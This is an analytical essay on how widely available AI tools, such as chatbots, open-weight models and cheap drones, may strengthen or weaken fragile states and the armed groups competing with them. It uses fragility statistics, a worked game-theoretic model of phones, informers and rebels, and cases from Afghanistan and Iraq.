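# How Widely Available AI May Strengthen or Hollow Out Low-Capacity States

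## Low-capacity states and the AI tools within their reach

A low-capacity state is one that cannot reliably perform basic functions in much of its territory, whatever its government intends. It may not know how many people it employs, may collect only a fraction of the taxes it is owed, and may have no working police post outside the larger towns. Cheap artificial intelligence (AI) tools are now available to the officials of such states and to the insurgents, militias and criminal networks that compete with those officials for money and obedience. An education ministry that cannot list its own teachers can use the same chatbot as an insurgent unit with a smartphone, often for free.

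Both cases have real counterparts. A payroll trial in Afghanistan addressed a problem like the ministry's, and former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, have described its use of chatbots. Nobody has settled which side benefits more from the tool. The ministry might find its missing teachers and stop paying ones who don't exist. It might also end up with a foreign contractor running its staff register and no official able to take the work back.

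### The parts of state capacity

State capacity is a state's ability to carry out its decisions: to tax, administer, deliver services and enforce its rules. Political scientists usually break it into parts. Wang (2025), in *Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making*, lists four: extractive capacity (raising money and other resources), coercive capacity (making people and agencies comply), delivery capacity (organising and providing public goods) and informational capacity (gathering and analysing the data behind decisions). Wang defines all four for countries racing to build their own AI, and applies them to the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore, none of which is a low-capacity state. In Chad or Haiti, the four capacities involve more basic tasks: customs officers passing on the duty they collect, patrols turning up, rural clinics having a nurse and refrigerated vaccines, and the government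 knowing that the nurse is there.

The parts depend on one another. A tax office that does not know who owns what cannot send out bills, and a treasury that collects little cannot pay for patrols. AI tools mostly affect the informational part, because they classify, predict and draft. Whether a gain there spreads to the other three parts depends on the tool's complements, the things it needs to be useful, such as electricity, data, trained staff and managers who act on its output. For example, a model can pick out the tax return most likely to be false, but an official still has to visit the taxpayer and must be paid well enough to resist a bribe.

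Informational capacity is closely related to legibility, which is how well a state can see the people and things it governs. The political scientist James C. Scott made the term familiar in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Registers, identity numbers, maps and accounts make a population legible, and a government with none of them has to rely on what local chiefs and officials choose to tell it. Legibility is equally useful for good and bad purposes. A government can use the same register to find its teachers or its opponents, and any group that seizes the capital gains control of that register too.

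A state hollows out when it keeps its formal offices but loses the real work, revenue, force or loyalty to others. A militia may collect the customs duties, for example, or soldiers may follow the commander who pays them over the ministry that appointed him. This can easily be missed in statistics on public services, because services sometimes improve while it happens. If a chatbot built abroad answers farmers' questions better than the agriculture office ever did, the farmers are better off, but the office may have even less reason to exist. A finding that an AI tool raised tax receipts or cut waiting times therefore doesn't show whether the state could run the tool itself after the donor or contractor leaves.

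### How many states are fragile

A fragile state is a low-capacity state whose authority is contested or whose survival is in doubt. Organisations that count fragile states use somewhat different definitions, and their totals differ widely.

Until mid-2026 the World Bank kept a single list for countries at war and countries with weak institutions. Its *FY26 List of Fragile and Conflict-affected Situations* has 38 entries, with 21 under conflict, including Ukraine, and 17 under institutional and social fragility, including Tuvalu. In July 2026 the Bank split the list in two, as its *Fragility, Conflict, and Violence* (2026) explains. One list covers conflict and has 24 countries. A country qualifies if at least 20 per cent of its people live in districts or provinces with elevated deaths from conflict, based on a year of records from ACLED, a project that logs political violence around the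 world. The other list covers countries that are eligible for the Bank's fund for the poorest borrowers and score below 3.0 on the Bank's own rating of policies and institutions. A country can be on both lists.

The World Bank's closest figures for the number of people involved are based on the old system. Hill, Khadan and Selcuk, in *Fragile and Conflict-Affected Situations*, count 39 economies on its list, and the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group puts the population of the listed countries at about 1.06 billion in 2023.

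The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, uses a broader definition. The OECD's *States of Fragility 2025* (2025) defines fragility as exposure to risk combined with too little resilience to manage, absorb or mitigate it, and applies the idea to communities as well as states. On that basis, the OECD's *The state of fragility in 2025* (2025) finds high fragility in 43 of 177 countries and territories and extreme fragility in another 18. These 61 places hold 2.1 billion people, a quarter of the world's population, and 72 per cent of its extreme poor. Ukraine is not among them. The OECD rates its overall fragility as medium to low because so much of the state has kept working through the war.

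These scores deserve some caution. The OECD's *Multidimensional Fragility Dashboard* (2026) reports that they draw on 56 indicators with values from 2023 or earlier, a few possibly as old as 2012, and that the OECD fills any gaps with estimates from the 15 most similar places. A state that cannot count its population may therefore have a score based partly on other countries' statistics. The OECD's list of 61 is still the better guide to which states have low capacity, although it also reflects factors such as environmental stress. The Bank's list of 24 shows where armed rivals are most clearly present and could compete with the state for the same tools.

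The OECD's list of fragile places changes slowly. Of the 56 it identified when it first applied its framework in 2016, 50 still have high or extreme fragility. Internet use spread through poor countries over the same years. Without a comparison group, we can't tell what effect the internet had, but this record is a reason to doubt that a new tool will lift countries out of fragility by itself.

### What is cheaply available in late 2026

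The most familiar tool is the chatbot, a form of generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code on request. People use it through a phone app or a messaging service. The World Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes services that also work by voice call or text message on a basic handset. People can use these without a smartphone and, by voice call, without being able to read.

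Anyone can download the trained parameters of open-weight models and run them without the developer's permission. The best of these models, mostly Chinese, are some months behind the leading closed models. Developers can adapt them to local languages and needs, and the World Bank lists DeepSeek, Kimi, Llama, Mistral and Qwen among the available families. The Bank also reports that closed models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have become considerably cheaper to use. Few ministries or militias mainly need difficult software, and a lag of some months probably matters little for the translation, drafting and sorting of records that they do need.

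The largest open-weight models are free to download but need expensive servers to run. Phones and laptops can run only what the World Bank calls "small AI", typically a cut-down model for one narrow job. The Bank's examples include Nuru, an app that diagnoses plant disease from a leaf. Nuru works on a phone with no internet connection, and it diagnosed disease better than agricultural extension officers, the government employees who advise farmers.

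Predictive AI, which estimates or classifies from data, is older and even cheaper. A model that ranks tax returns by their likelihood of fraud can run on an ordinary laptop, but somebody must first assemble the returns, which is most of the work in a low-capacity state.

Cheap drones are the last of these tools. Ordinary commercial drones can hold a position, follow a route and fly home with little help from a pilot, and software adds some ability to recognise what is on camera. Unlike a chatbot, a drone is a physical object that someone has to buy, import and repair.

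### Electricity, signal and language

All of this assumes a charged battery and, for most uses, a connection. The World Bank reports how unevenly countries have them:

| | Low-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| People with access to electricity, 2023 | less than half | nearly all |
| People using the internet, 2024 | about a quarter | 93% |
| Adults who own a mobile phone, 2024 | 63% | 95% |
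| Price of a typical smartphone, as a share of monthly income | about 60% | about 4% |
| Price of a small fixed broadband plan, as a share of monthly income | 29% | about 1% |
| Internet users who had adopted ChatGPT, April 2025 | 0.7% | nearly 25% |

Combining the second and last rows gives roughly two ChatGPT users per thousand people in low-income countries in the spring of 2025. The figure is more than a year and a half old and leaves out every other chatbot, so the share of people using any chatbot today is surely higher. But AI is "widely available" only to people with a phone and a signal, and in the poorest countries most people do not have both.

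Income group is only a proxy for fragility. Of the 61 states and territories the OECD classes as fragile, 34 are middle-income and 26 are low-income. In lower-middle-income countries, about half the population is online.

Averages also don't show that poor coverage handicaps a government more than an armed group when a tool has to work across the whole country. A ministry that wants every head teacher to report attendance by phone needs power and signal at every school, while an armed unit needs only one charged phone and a place with reception. In rural sub-Saharan Africa in 2024, 32 per cent of schools had no regular electricity and 68 per cent had no consistent internet access, according to the World Bank. Poor coverage matters much less for work done in one office, because an audit team in the capital with a generator can run a predictive model even if villages have no power or internet.

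Paying for the better tools can also be difficult. The Bank notes that firms in some developing countries struggle to get foreign currency or use credit cards to buy access to foreign models. Public agencies with tight budgets and slow treasuries may well have the same problem.

Language narrows access further. People in Africa speak more than 2,000 languages, and AI developers have little digitised text in most of them to train on. Having more speakers does not guarantee a language more data. Catalan, Finnish and Swedish count as well supplied, while Hausa, Swahili and Zulu do not. The World Bank cites a finding that ChatGPT recognised only 10 to 20 per cent of sentences in Hausa, which 94 million people speak in Nigeria. Models improve quickly, so the figure may understate what current ones can do. Some developers are working on the gap. The African company Lelapa AI, for example, trained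 its model InkubaLM on five African languages. Where the gap remains, chatbots most help people who already read English or French, whether they are civil servants or insurgents' media officers.

### Phones and the internet as a precedent

Mobile phones and the internet are the closest precedent for AI tools. They were also general-purpose tools, cheap enough for governments, citizens and rebels, and they often arrived in places that had never had a landline. Researchers have had about two decades to measure their effects. AI tools run on the same towers and handsets, so they reach largely the same places, though they have spread faster. The World Bank estimates that the internet took six years longer to reach 3 per cent of people in developing countries than in rich ones, compared with a lag of five months for ChatGPT.

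The comparison weakens in two places. First, AI supplies expertise as well as communication. A phone can connect its owner to someone who knows the answer, if such a person exists and is available, while a chatbot can often give the answer itself. The World Bank describes how this might help a country short of specialists. Training a doctor takes almost a decade, but AI can take over some of the expert tasks in a job so that less qualified people can do the rest, or it can help a junior worker do what once required a senior one. For example, a junior extension officer with an advisory tool could identify a pest or interpret a soil reading that used to require a trained agronomist. The gains should be largest in places where the fewest people have the skill.

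That reasoning applies equally to an armed group with no accountant, translator or engineer. The Bank acknowledges that it is mostly economic theory so far, with causal evidence still being gathered. One Kenyan result counts against its simplest version. A WhatsApp-based assistant that advised small business owners on stock, customers and marketing helped only those whose businesses were already doing well, because they were better at choosing which advice to follow. If the same holds for officials and insurgents, widely available expertise will favour whichever organisation is already more competent, which in some districts is not the state.

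The other difference is that users usually reach the tool through a company. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can record a request, refuse it, or close the account. Mobile operators have comparable powers over calls, but they work under local licences, and even a weak government can often order them to hand over records or shut down a tower. The leading AI companies are mostly in the United States and China, where a minister from Bamako or Port-au-Prince has little influence. Foreign companies therefore hold the power to cut off both an armed group and the government's own ministries. Monitoring by the provider also doesn't always prevent harm. The World Bank reports that in 2025 a cyberespionage group used Anthropic's Claude in attempts to breach about 30 companies and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases.

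When users run an open-weight model on their own machines, no provider can read insurgents' questions or shut off a ministry's tool over an unpaid bill or a change in sanctions. Users give up some quality and any help the provider offered when things went wrong. The supply of new open models is also not assured. The World Bank finds that the open share of newly released notable models has fallen steadily since 2020, but developers cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

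## A formal model of phones, informers and rebels

When a phone company puts up a tower in a contested district, insurgents can use it to coordinate attacks, and villagers can use it to report the insurgents. *Coordination and security* (2015), by the political scientists Jacob Shapiro and David Siegel, models this trade-off as a game in which each player picks the action that serves it best, given what it expects the others to do. The model is about mobile phones, but most of its terms would fit any tool that a government, its citizens and its armed opponents all get at roughly the same time.

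### The parent model

Shapiro and Siegel adapted a model from *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?* (Berman, Shapiro and Felter, 2011), which built on a model of street gangs and their neighbours. In the 2011 version, the government decides how much to spend on services and on fighting rebels, while the rebels decide how much violence to attempt. The community watches both and then decides how much to tell the government. The government's chance of controlling the territory is its military effectiveness multiplied by the information it receives, so the chance is zero if either is zero.

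The government in this model doesn't care about civilians' welfare. It provides services because people who benefit from government control have more reason to inform on the rebels, and it needs the information. Berman and colleagues tested the idea on records of attacks in Iraq and found that spending on small local reconstruction projects reduced violence. Berman and Matanock (2015) review this research in *The Empiricists' Insurgency* and put the effect at 1.6 fewer incidents per 100,000 residents over half a year for each dollar spent per head. They report that the spending had no statistically significant effect in districts without troops.

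In the basic 2011 model, tips are anonymous and nobody is punished for them. Shapiro and Siegel add punishment and let phones change how likely it is. They also stop treating the government as a player, so its services and military skill become fixed numbers.

### How the game works

The game has three steps:

1. The rebels choose a level of violence, v.
2. The community chooses how much information, i, to share with the government.
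3. Chance decides who controls the territory. The government wins it with probability p = γ(i + e), and if the rebels win it instead, they carry out the violence.

The rebels move first because violence takes preparation, whereas a villager can decide to make a call at the last minute. Five parameters describe the setting, and phones can change most of them.

| Parameter | Meaning | Likely effect of phones |
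|---|---|---|
| γ | The government's ability to turn information into control of territory | May raise it |
| e | Information from intercepted calls and other sources that don't depend on the community | Raise it, if rebels use phones and the government can listen |
| r | The harm rebels can do to people who inform | None directly |
| α | The shelter phones give informers, who face retaliation with probability 1 − α | Raise it from zero |
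| τ | The saving phones give rebels when they organise violence | Raise it from zero |

The shelter, α, comes from ordinary features of a phone. Shapiro and Weidmann (2015), in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, point out that people can call from a private place, send a text that nobody overhears, and avoid meeting a government contact in person. These features protect informers only if the rebels can't see who has been calling whom.

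If the government wins control, the community receives services worth g but loses n, the value it places on having the rebels in charge. If the rebels win, the community suffers the violence, v.

### The ceiling on violence

To see when people inform, suppose that the community's utility is linear, so that each extra unit of services or violence matters as much as the last. (Shapiro and Siegel's own version has diminishing returns.) One more unit of information raises the government's chance of control by γ. Having the government in control, and not the rebels, is worth g − n + v to the community, because people gain the services, lose the rulers they may have preferred and escape the violence. The expected gain from sharing that unit is therefore γ(g − n + v). The expected cost is (1 − α)r, the harm from retaliation times the chance that it happens. People inform when the gain exceeds the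 cost, which means when

v > (1 − α)r/γ − (g − n).

The right-hand side is a ceiling on violence. At or below it, the community tells the government nothing. Above it, the community tells everything it knows, because the gain and the downside of sharing each unit of information stay the same however much it shares, so it has no reason to stop halfway.

The rebels know where the ceiling is. Their preferred level of violence is the one they would choose if they were sure nobody would inform. If it is below the ceiling, they choose it. If it is above, they can either limit violence to the ceiling, so that nobody informs, or exceed the ceiling and accept that people will inform. They exceed it only when informing does them little damage, and this is the only case in which anyone informs. When they stop at the ceiling, the threat of informing is enough to restrain them.

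Phones therefore have opposing effects on violence. They protect informers (a higher α), which lowers the ceiling, but they also make coordination easier (a higher τ), which raises the level of violence the rebels would like to reach without moving the ceiling. Better interception and a greater ability to act on information generally reduce violence. Contrary to the usual pattern, violence can also fall when the community becomes slightly more tolerant. This happens if the rebels had been accepting some informing and now find it worthwhile to reduce violence to the new ceiling to keep people silent.

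### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative. Let r = 2, g − n = 1 and e = 0. The rebels' benefit from violence is 4√v if they control the territory, and their cost of organising it is (v(1 − τ))²/2 whether or not they control the territory. Phones raise α from 0 to 0.5 and τ from 0 to 0.3. Two governments differ only in their ability to act on information, γ, which is 0.5 for the stronger and 0.25 for the weaker.

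Without phones, the rebels' preferred level of violence, v, is where the benefit of an extra unit equals its cost. This means 2/√v = v, so v is about 1.6. With phones the cost falls, the condition becomes 2/√v = 0.49v, and the preferred level rises to about 2.6.

| | Stronger state, no phones | Stronger state, phones | Weaker state, no phones | Weaker state, phones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 3 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
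| Rebels' preferred violence | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Actual violence | 1.6 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Rebels' payoff | 3.78 | 3.76 | 3.78 | 4.79 |

In the stronger state, phones lower the ceiling from 3 to 1, below the level of violence the rebels want. If the rebels exceeded it, the community would inform, giving the government an even chance of control. The rebels' best payoff would then be about 1.9, so they hold violence at 1. In the weaker state, the ceiling also falls, from 7 to 3, but it is still too high to restrain the rebels, and violence rises from 1.6 to 2.6.

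The phones, the villagers and the rebels are identical in both states. A tip to the weaker government is worth half as much, so people put up with much more violence before informing is worth the risk. With these numbers, phones reduce violence only if γ is above about 0.39. Interception doesn't make up for this. If phones also raised e from 0 to 0.2, violence in the weaker state would still be about 2.5.

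Nobody informs in any of the example's four columns, and there are no intercepts, so p is zero throughout and the government never controls the territory. Phones reduce attacks in the district under the stronger state, but the rebels still run it. A fall in attacks is therefore weak evidence that a state has recovered any authority, because the rebels might only have limited their violence to what their neighbours will tolerate.

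### Why the authors exclude low-capacity states

Shapiro and Siegel say this model is wrong for insurgencies against low-capacity states, such as the conflict in the Democratic Republic of Congo. It doesn't fit them because it separates the production of violence from the fight for territory. The level of violence, v, does not appear in p = γ(i + e), so rebels in the model can't win ground by fighting harder. That is a fair simplification when the government is so strong that it would almost certainly control any place where it knew who the rebels were. Shapiro and Siegel's examples include Colombia, the Philippines, and Iraq while Coalition forces were there. In eastern Congo, an armed group can take a town by beating the garrison, whatever the townspeople have told the army.

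The worked example breaks this condition. With γ = 0.25, a government that knew everything would still have only one chance in four of holding the territory. The weaker-state columns show why γ matters, but they are not a forecast for Congo. If fighting harder also won territory, easier coordination would increase both the damage rebels do and the ground they hold, and the columns would understate how much phones help them. Violence might also fall after a quick rebel victory because nobody is left to fight. The model cannot distinguish these outcomes.

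Some of the reasoning still holds because it never depended on the game. Berman and Matanock distinguish "irregular" conflicts, in which the government is clearly stronger, from conflicts in which both sides have similar capacity, such as the Liberian civil war, where both had little. When the sides are evenly matched, they argue, even knowing where the enemy commander sleeps is of little use if he is behind well-defended lines. Shapiro and Weidmann make the related point that many African governments lack the means to exploit information about insurgents. So it still seems sound to say that information is only as useful to a low-capacity state as its ability to act on it. But any prediction about how much violence there will be has to be dropped, along with the reassuring idea that the threat of informers keeps rebels in check.

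The list of parameters also remains useful as a set of questions, which is roughly how Shapiro and Siegel recommend using it. They don't think anyone can code the parameters comparably across conflicts, but they think people who know a particular conflict can judge, for example, whether rebels could punish informers before phones arrived.

The exclusion applies to areas within countries more than to whole countries. Writing while the Islamic State held parts of Iraq and Syria, Shapiro and Siegel said their model would fit Baghdad or Damascus, where government forces could move freely, but not the Iraq-Syria border, where they could not operate. Many fragile states probably have a similar divide between the capital and the countryside.

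A foreign ally can also bring a district within the model's scope. Berman and Matanock note that Western intervention tends to create the imbalance of force that makes tips valuable, citing the French-led operation in Mali in 2013. But the ability to act on tips then belongs largely to the ally. The state may look more capable while the foreign troops stay, then lose most of its γ when they leave.

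### Why the Taliban attacked towers and Iraqi insurgents spared them

In a summary of the model for the political science site Good Authority, Shapiro and Siegel predict that insurgents will attack phone towers where phones help the government more, and protect them where phones help the insurgents more. Afghanistan seems to be an example of the first case and Iraq of the second.

In February 2008 the Taliban gave Afghan phone companies three days to start switching off their signals from 5 pm to 3 am. A Taliban spokesman said foreign troops were using the signals to track fighters (Emirates 24/7, *Taliban give three-day ultimatum to Afghan phone companies to stop signal*, 2008), a complaint about e in the model. NATO and Afghan officials said the Taliban wanted to stop villagers from reporting them (CIO Insight, *Taliban Shuts Mobile Networks in Afghan Province*, 2008), which is closer to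 α.

Both fears made sense because somebody could act on the information. In 2017, during an intense American air campaign, the Taliban ordered phone companies in Ghazni province to shut down from 6 pm to 6 am and destroyed several towers in three days. VOA's *Taliban Warns Phone Companies to Shut Down Their Coverage in Ghazni* linked the shutdown to the air campaign and reported that US forces had dropped 751 bombs in September alone. Much of the γ that the Taliban feared therefore came from American forces. Shapiro and Siegel add that the Taliban may have gained little from phones, since they seem to have avoided them for fear of interception.

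Extortion is a rival explanation. An AFP report in Dawn (2016) describes Taliban leaders demanding that four phone companies pay them as much tax as they paid the government, in return for not attacking masts and staff. This could account for many of the threats and some of the destroyed towers. It explains the night-time shutdowns less well, because a network that is switched off earns nothing for the Taliban to tax. Dawn also reported a blackout of nearly two weeks in Helmand as fighting escalated there, which looks more like a military measure than a way to collect money. The Taliban could have had both motives, and a group that wants to tax phone companies and also shut down their networks at night has good reason to leave most towers standing.

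Insurgents in Iraq attacked water and electricity networks but mostly left the phone network alone. Analysts told UPI that insurgents spared towers because they had come to depend on phones (Goto, *Potential Seen In Iraq's Telecom Rebirth*, 2005). In Fallujah, insurgents even threatened to attack the operator Iraqna if it failed to install a mast (Mail & Guardian, *Iraq phone chief tries to tempt investors*, 2005).

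The Fallujah story should be treated with some caution because it came from Siyamend Othman, the head of Iraq's telecoms regulator, who was trying to attract investors at the time. RCR Wireless News reported in *Iraqi regulator says profits reason carriers want license extensions* (2006) that he repeated the argument while resisting operators who wanted longer licences because of the danger. Even if insurgents spared the masts, the people who maintained them were not always safe. A week before that report, attackers ambushed an Iraqna convoy, killing ten people and kidnapping two engineers.

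Shapiro and Siegel explain the contrast mainly through τ. Iraqi insurgents relied on bombings, which phones helped them carry out, so they had more to gain from coverage than the Taliban did. The groups' strategies also differed. Al-Qaeda in Iraq wanted its attacks to provoke a reaction that would draw the wider population into the conflict, and phones help people organise faster. The Taliban were arguably building rural support more slowly and needed to avoid attracting government force meanwhile.

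This explanation fits the Taliban better than the Iraqi insurgents, who also faced American forces that were very able to intercept calls and act on tips. The Americans wanted coverage too, and in early 2007 they worked with Iraqna to restore it west of Fallujah, near the town where insurgents had demanded a mast two years earlier. An American officer told Shapiro and Siegel that intelligence improved greatly as a result. Statistical work on Iraq also links new coverage to fewer attacks. Shapiro and Siegel conclude in a footnote that the insurgents must have miscalculated to some extent.

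The worked example suggests that rebels could also be right to welcome towers that reduce violence. In the stronger state, phones cut violence by more than a third but leave the rebels' payoff almost unchanged, because organising is now easier. If τ were 0.4 instead of 0.3, violence would still fall to 1, but the rebels' payoff would rise to 3.82, slightly higher than before phones arrived. With a small amount of interception (e at 0.1), the payoff would drop to 3.62, and the rebels would be better off without the towers. How often phones gave fighters away may therefore have mattered more to a group like the Taliban than how many attacks phones allowed.

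That flexibility is also a weakness. If small changes in parameters that nobody can measure produce either answer, the model can fit almost any treatment of towers after the event. Insurgents' behaviour has changed within the same country. *Iraq* (Roggio, 2013) recorded insurgents bombing five communications towers in Mosul. *IS group cuts phones in Iraq city* (AP, 2014) reported that in November 2014 the Islamic State, by then in control of the city, blocked all mobile networks there and accused informants of tipping off coalition forces. This fits the model quite well, since coalition forces could act on a tip from Mosul even though the Iraqi state had lost the city. But *Silent Mosul* (Shamdeen, 2014) reported rumours that the group had acted because it could no longer profit from the phone companies.

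Lundquist (2012), in *Nigeria*, reported that suspected Boko Haram militants destroyed at least 24 phone masts in four northern Nigerian cities. The Nigerian state had much less capacity than the American-backed forces in Afghanistan or Iraq, so attacks on masts are not a reliable sign that a government can use what people tell it.

The Taliban have reversed their position on interception since they took power in 2021. Their leader has ordered phone companies to give calls and personal data to the intelligence agency, according to local sources cited by Amu TV in *Sources*.

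### Which parameters AI might move

Shapiro and Siegel do not discuss AI, so extending their parameters to it is speculative. Their warning about low-capacity states also applies to this extension.

AI would affect armed groups most directly through τ, since a chatbot can translate, draft messages and keep accounts. How much this helps depends on what a group could do before. Shapiro and Siegel expect phones to add little to rebels' coordination where people could already communicate easily out of the state's sight, as in the Niger Delta, and more where roadblocks and surveillance had made this hard, as in Syrian cities. By the same logic, AI would help a group without a translator more than one that already has translators. The Kenyan business assistant is a reason to doubt this, because it helped only firms that were already doing well.

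A phone tower makes it easier for rebels to coordinate, but it also makes it safer for villagers to inform on them. AI tools can help rebels without helping informers. The Jamestown Foundation notes in *Security Risks of Centralized Satellite Internet in Junta-Led Sahel States* that portable satellite kits can connect armed groups without any local network. Sicolo (2026) reports in *The dual role of satellite internet in fragile contexts* that criminals smuggle Starlink terminals across the Sahel into countries where the terminals are still illegal. A group with a satellite link, or with an open-weight model on a laptop, could raise its τ while the villagers around it still have no signal and no safer way to inform.

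Speech recognition and machine translation might raise e by letting a small government agency search far more intercepted calls than its staff could listen to, though they would work less well in languages such as Hausa. AI could raise or lower α. A voice service in a local language might let people report attacks without writing, but an armed group could also use AI to search confiscated phones or a captured register for likely informers.

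More tips would not always mean more information. Berman and Matanock mention anecdotal evidence that insurgents feed tip lines with misinformation when they can. Generative AI makes plausible false reports easy to produce, and real tips are less useful if officials have to pick each one out from hundreds of invented ones. In the model this would act like a lower γ. AI might help sort the reports, but γ also depends on things software doesn't supply, such as fuel, vehicles and soldiers who turn up. In a low-capacity state, AI tools would probably improve γ less than any other parameter, except perhaps where cheap drones can replace patrols.

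AI could also change what people get from government control. The term g covers only services that people lose if the rebels take over. A foreign chatbot that gives farming or medical advice equally well under either side adds nothing to g, so it could make people better off without giving them more reason to side with the state. It raises what Shapiro and Siegel call baseline consumption, which people have whoever is in charge. In their version of the model, which has diminishing returns, higher baseline consumption makes people less likely to inform, because they feel a given amount of violence less.

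A large rise in e might weaken the state's reasons to provide services. In the parent model, a government indifferent to civilians serves them only because it needs their information. If it could learn the same things from intercepted calls, it would have less reason to staff their clinics.

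## Arguments about who gains from cheap AI

People disagree about whether AI will strengthen low-capacity states, and so far they rely more on argument than on measurement. Economists at the World Bank expect the largest gains where skills are scarcest. Other development researchers expect those same places to gain least, because they lack everything else the tools need. Some security analysts think small armed groups will find AI easier to use than large governments will. Some writers on AI safety worry that rulers will stop needing their own soldiers and officials. More than one of these views could be right, since the same tool might help both a tax office and a militia.

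### Scarce skills

The optimistic case rests on what economists call "weak links". Many kinds of output depend on a series of steps and are limited by the worst one, so improving that step is worth more than improving a step that already works well. For example, a country short of electricity benefits most from technology that supplies electricity. The World Bank applies the same logic to skills, as in revenue authorities that lack the capacity to assess what taxpayers owe.

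AI could also help a state make better use of what it already owns. A government database has little effect if officials only file records in it. The Bank argues that analysts with AI tools could use it to forecast needs and make better decisions. A state with reasonably complete records could gain this way at little cost.

Evidence from Sierra Leone gives the skill-shortage argument some support. *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025) compared a chatbot's answers to teachers' questions with web search results. A search engine can only return existing pages, few of which are written for poorly equipped schools, while a chatbot can combine existing material into an answer that fits the classroom. The chatbot used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early model by today's standards, and its prompt mentioned the teachers' limited resources but not their country. A shortage of local material may therefore make AI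 more useful compared with the alternatives, even though it leaves developers with less to train on.

The same study suggests that such systems may add to skills people already have, and that users with less education may need more refined designs. A trained teacher can recognise a bad lesson plan, but a bad set of accounts may go unnoticed in a ministry with no accountants. AI could therefore be least reliable in the offices where trained staff are scarcest.

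### Missing complements

Weak-links reasoning can also lead to the opposite conclusion. Strengthening the weakest link helps only until the next-weakest one limits the result, and a low-capacity state may have several links that are about equally weak, so strengthening one may help little.

*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), which draws on assessments of AI systems in poorer countries, gives the example of a model that predicts landslides. Even an accurate forecast saves nobody unless the state can get the warning from an office to a village and move people to safety. In several of the assessments, the most important findings were mainly about problems outside the model. The data systems could not sustain it, or the institutions had neither the authority nor the staff to respond to its output, and nobody had planned for either problem.

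An AI tool can also use up the capacity it depends on. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (2025) describes ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India. It struggled because it required extra work from supervisors, who had no time for it. The paper concludes that AI strengthens institutions that already function but can't replace missing infrastructure or expertise.

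In *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026), Jamie Elsey and Ruby Emerson of the research organisation Rethink Priorities give the broadest statement of the complements argument. They argue that AI tools for government require institutional strength and do not create it. For example, a tax model is no use if nobody is willing to collect from powerful people. They also warn of "isomorphic mimicry", in which a government copies the outward form of good administration without the substance. A finance ministry might install a fraud dashboard and keep paying the same fraudulent invoices, yet look stronger to a visiting donor than a ministry with an honest auditor and no dashboard.

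Poor countries may also have more to gain from simpler software. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) estimates which kinds of technology could automate work in different countries. AI plays a material part in about 35 per cent of the automatable tasks at the low-income end and more than 70 per cent at the high-income end. In low-income countries, ordinary rule-based software accounts for over half of the automatable tasks. These estimates cover what technology could do, not whether an office would benefit, but they suggest that a ministry with messy payroll records might start with a simple rule that flags two salaries going to one bank account.

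Supporters of the skill-shortage argument can reply that AI sometimes supplies the missing complement. It can turn paper records into data, translate a form, or read instructions aloud to someone who can't read. Designers can also choose tasks that need few complements. These replies are stronger when the missing complement is information than when it is vehicles or wages.

A formula shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose a service needs a skilled decision and several other things to work. Let s be the chance that the skill is available and c the chance that everything else is in place, so the service works with probability s × c. If AI always supplied the skill, the probability would rise to c, a gain of (1 − s) × c. In a low-capacity state, 1 − s is large, which is the World Bank's point, but c is small.

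Either weaker or stronger states can gain more from AI, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a service needs a skill that is available 20 per cent of the time in the weaker state and 80 per cent in the stronger one, and AI makes it always available. The service also needs four other things. If each is present with probability 0.7 in the weaker state, AI raises the service's success rate there from 5 to 24 per cent. If each is present with probability 0.95 in the stronger state, the success rate rises from 65 to 81 per cent. The weaker state gains slightly more, although its service still fails about three times out of four. But if the probability in the weaker state is 0.6, its gain drops to 10 percentage points and the stronger state gains more. Knowing how few experts a country has is therefore not enough to predict how much AI will help it.

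### Small groups and small jobs

Armed groups might avoid the complements problem because they attempt smaller tasks. Brookings' *Democratizing harm*, from about 2021, made an early form of this argument. It noted that only well-resourced states and the groups they sponsored had recently been able to use AI in drones, cyberattacks and online influence campaigns, and that cheap commercial products were making these uses available to others.

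In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism* (2026), Brian Fishman, who used to lead Facebook's work against terrorist groups, accepts that states have enormous advantages in developing AI. He thinks armed groups are better placed to use crude versions of it, because they tolerate errors that would stop an army and badly need to improve their odds. Modest open-weight models, which can be run where no provider can monitor them, are good enough for many of their purposes. Fishman also argues that making unskilled people more capable matters as much as making experts more capable. He declares a commercial interest, as co-founder of a company that sells safety services to AI developers.

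The more complements a use of AI needs, the less likely it is that all of them are present. Suppose, for illustration, that each complement is present with probability 0.7, independently of the others. A ministry's system for recording teacher attendance might need five: electricity, a signal, a current staff list, a trained clerk and a manager who acts on absences. The probability that all five are present is 0.7⁵, or 17 per cent. An armed group that wants to translate a statement might need only a working phone and someone who can check the result, and it would have both with probability 0.7², or 49 per cent.

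The gap depends heavily on the assumptions, as these variations show:

| Invented assumption | Use that needs five complements | Use that needs two |
|---|---|---|
| Each complement is present with probability 0.7, independently | 17% | 49% |
| The same, but with three separate attempts and one success enough | 42% | 87% |
| The complements are either all present or all absent | 70% | 70% |
| Outside help raises each complement to 0.9, for the five-part use only | 59% | 49% |

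Repeated attempts favour a group that has to succeed only sometimes. A ministry can also try again, but a single success does it little good, because an attendance system has to work every month. However, failures tend to occur together. A district without electricity probably also lacks a signal and trained clerks. If complements always arrived or failed together, the number of complements a use needed would make no difference. Real districts must lie somewhere between the first row and the third.

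Outside help can reverse the result. Donors can pay for generators, training and data entry, and few of them would do the same for a militia. But the ministry returns to the first row if the donor leaves and nobody takes over the costs. *Statehood Without Capacity* (2026) argues that transfers from abroad may also keep a weak state from collapsing while reducing its incentive to raise revenue, bring its armed forces under one command and discipline its administration. Armed groups can have foreign sponsors too. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) considers the objection that fighters in poor countries will lack the knowledge and computing power for advanced systems. It answers that sponsors could supply them, as Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates are accused of doing with drones and weapons in Sudan. Fighters could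 also obtain such systems through smuggling or as prices fall.

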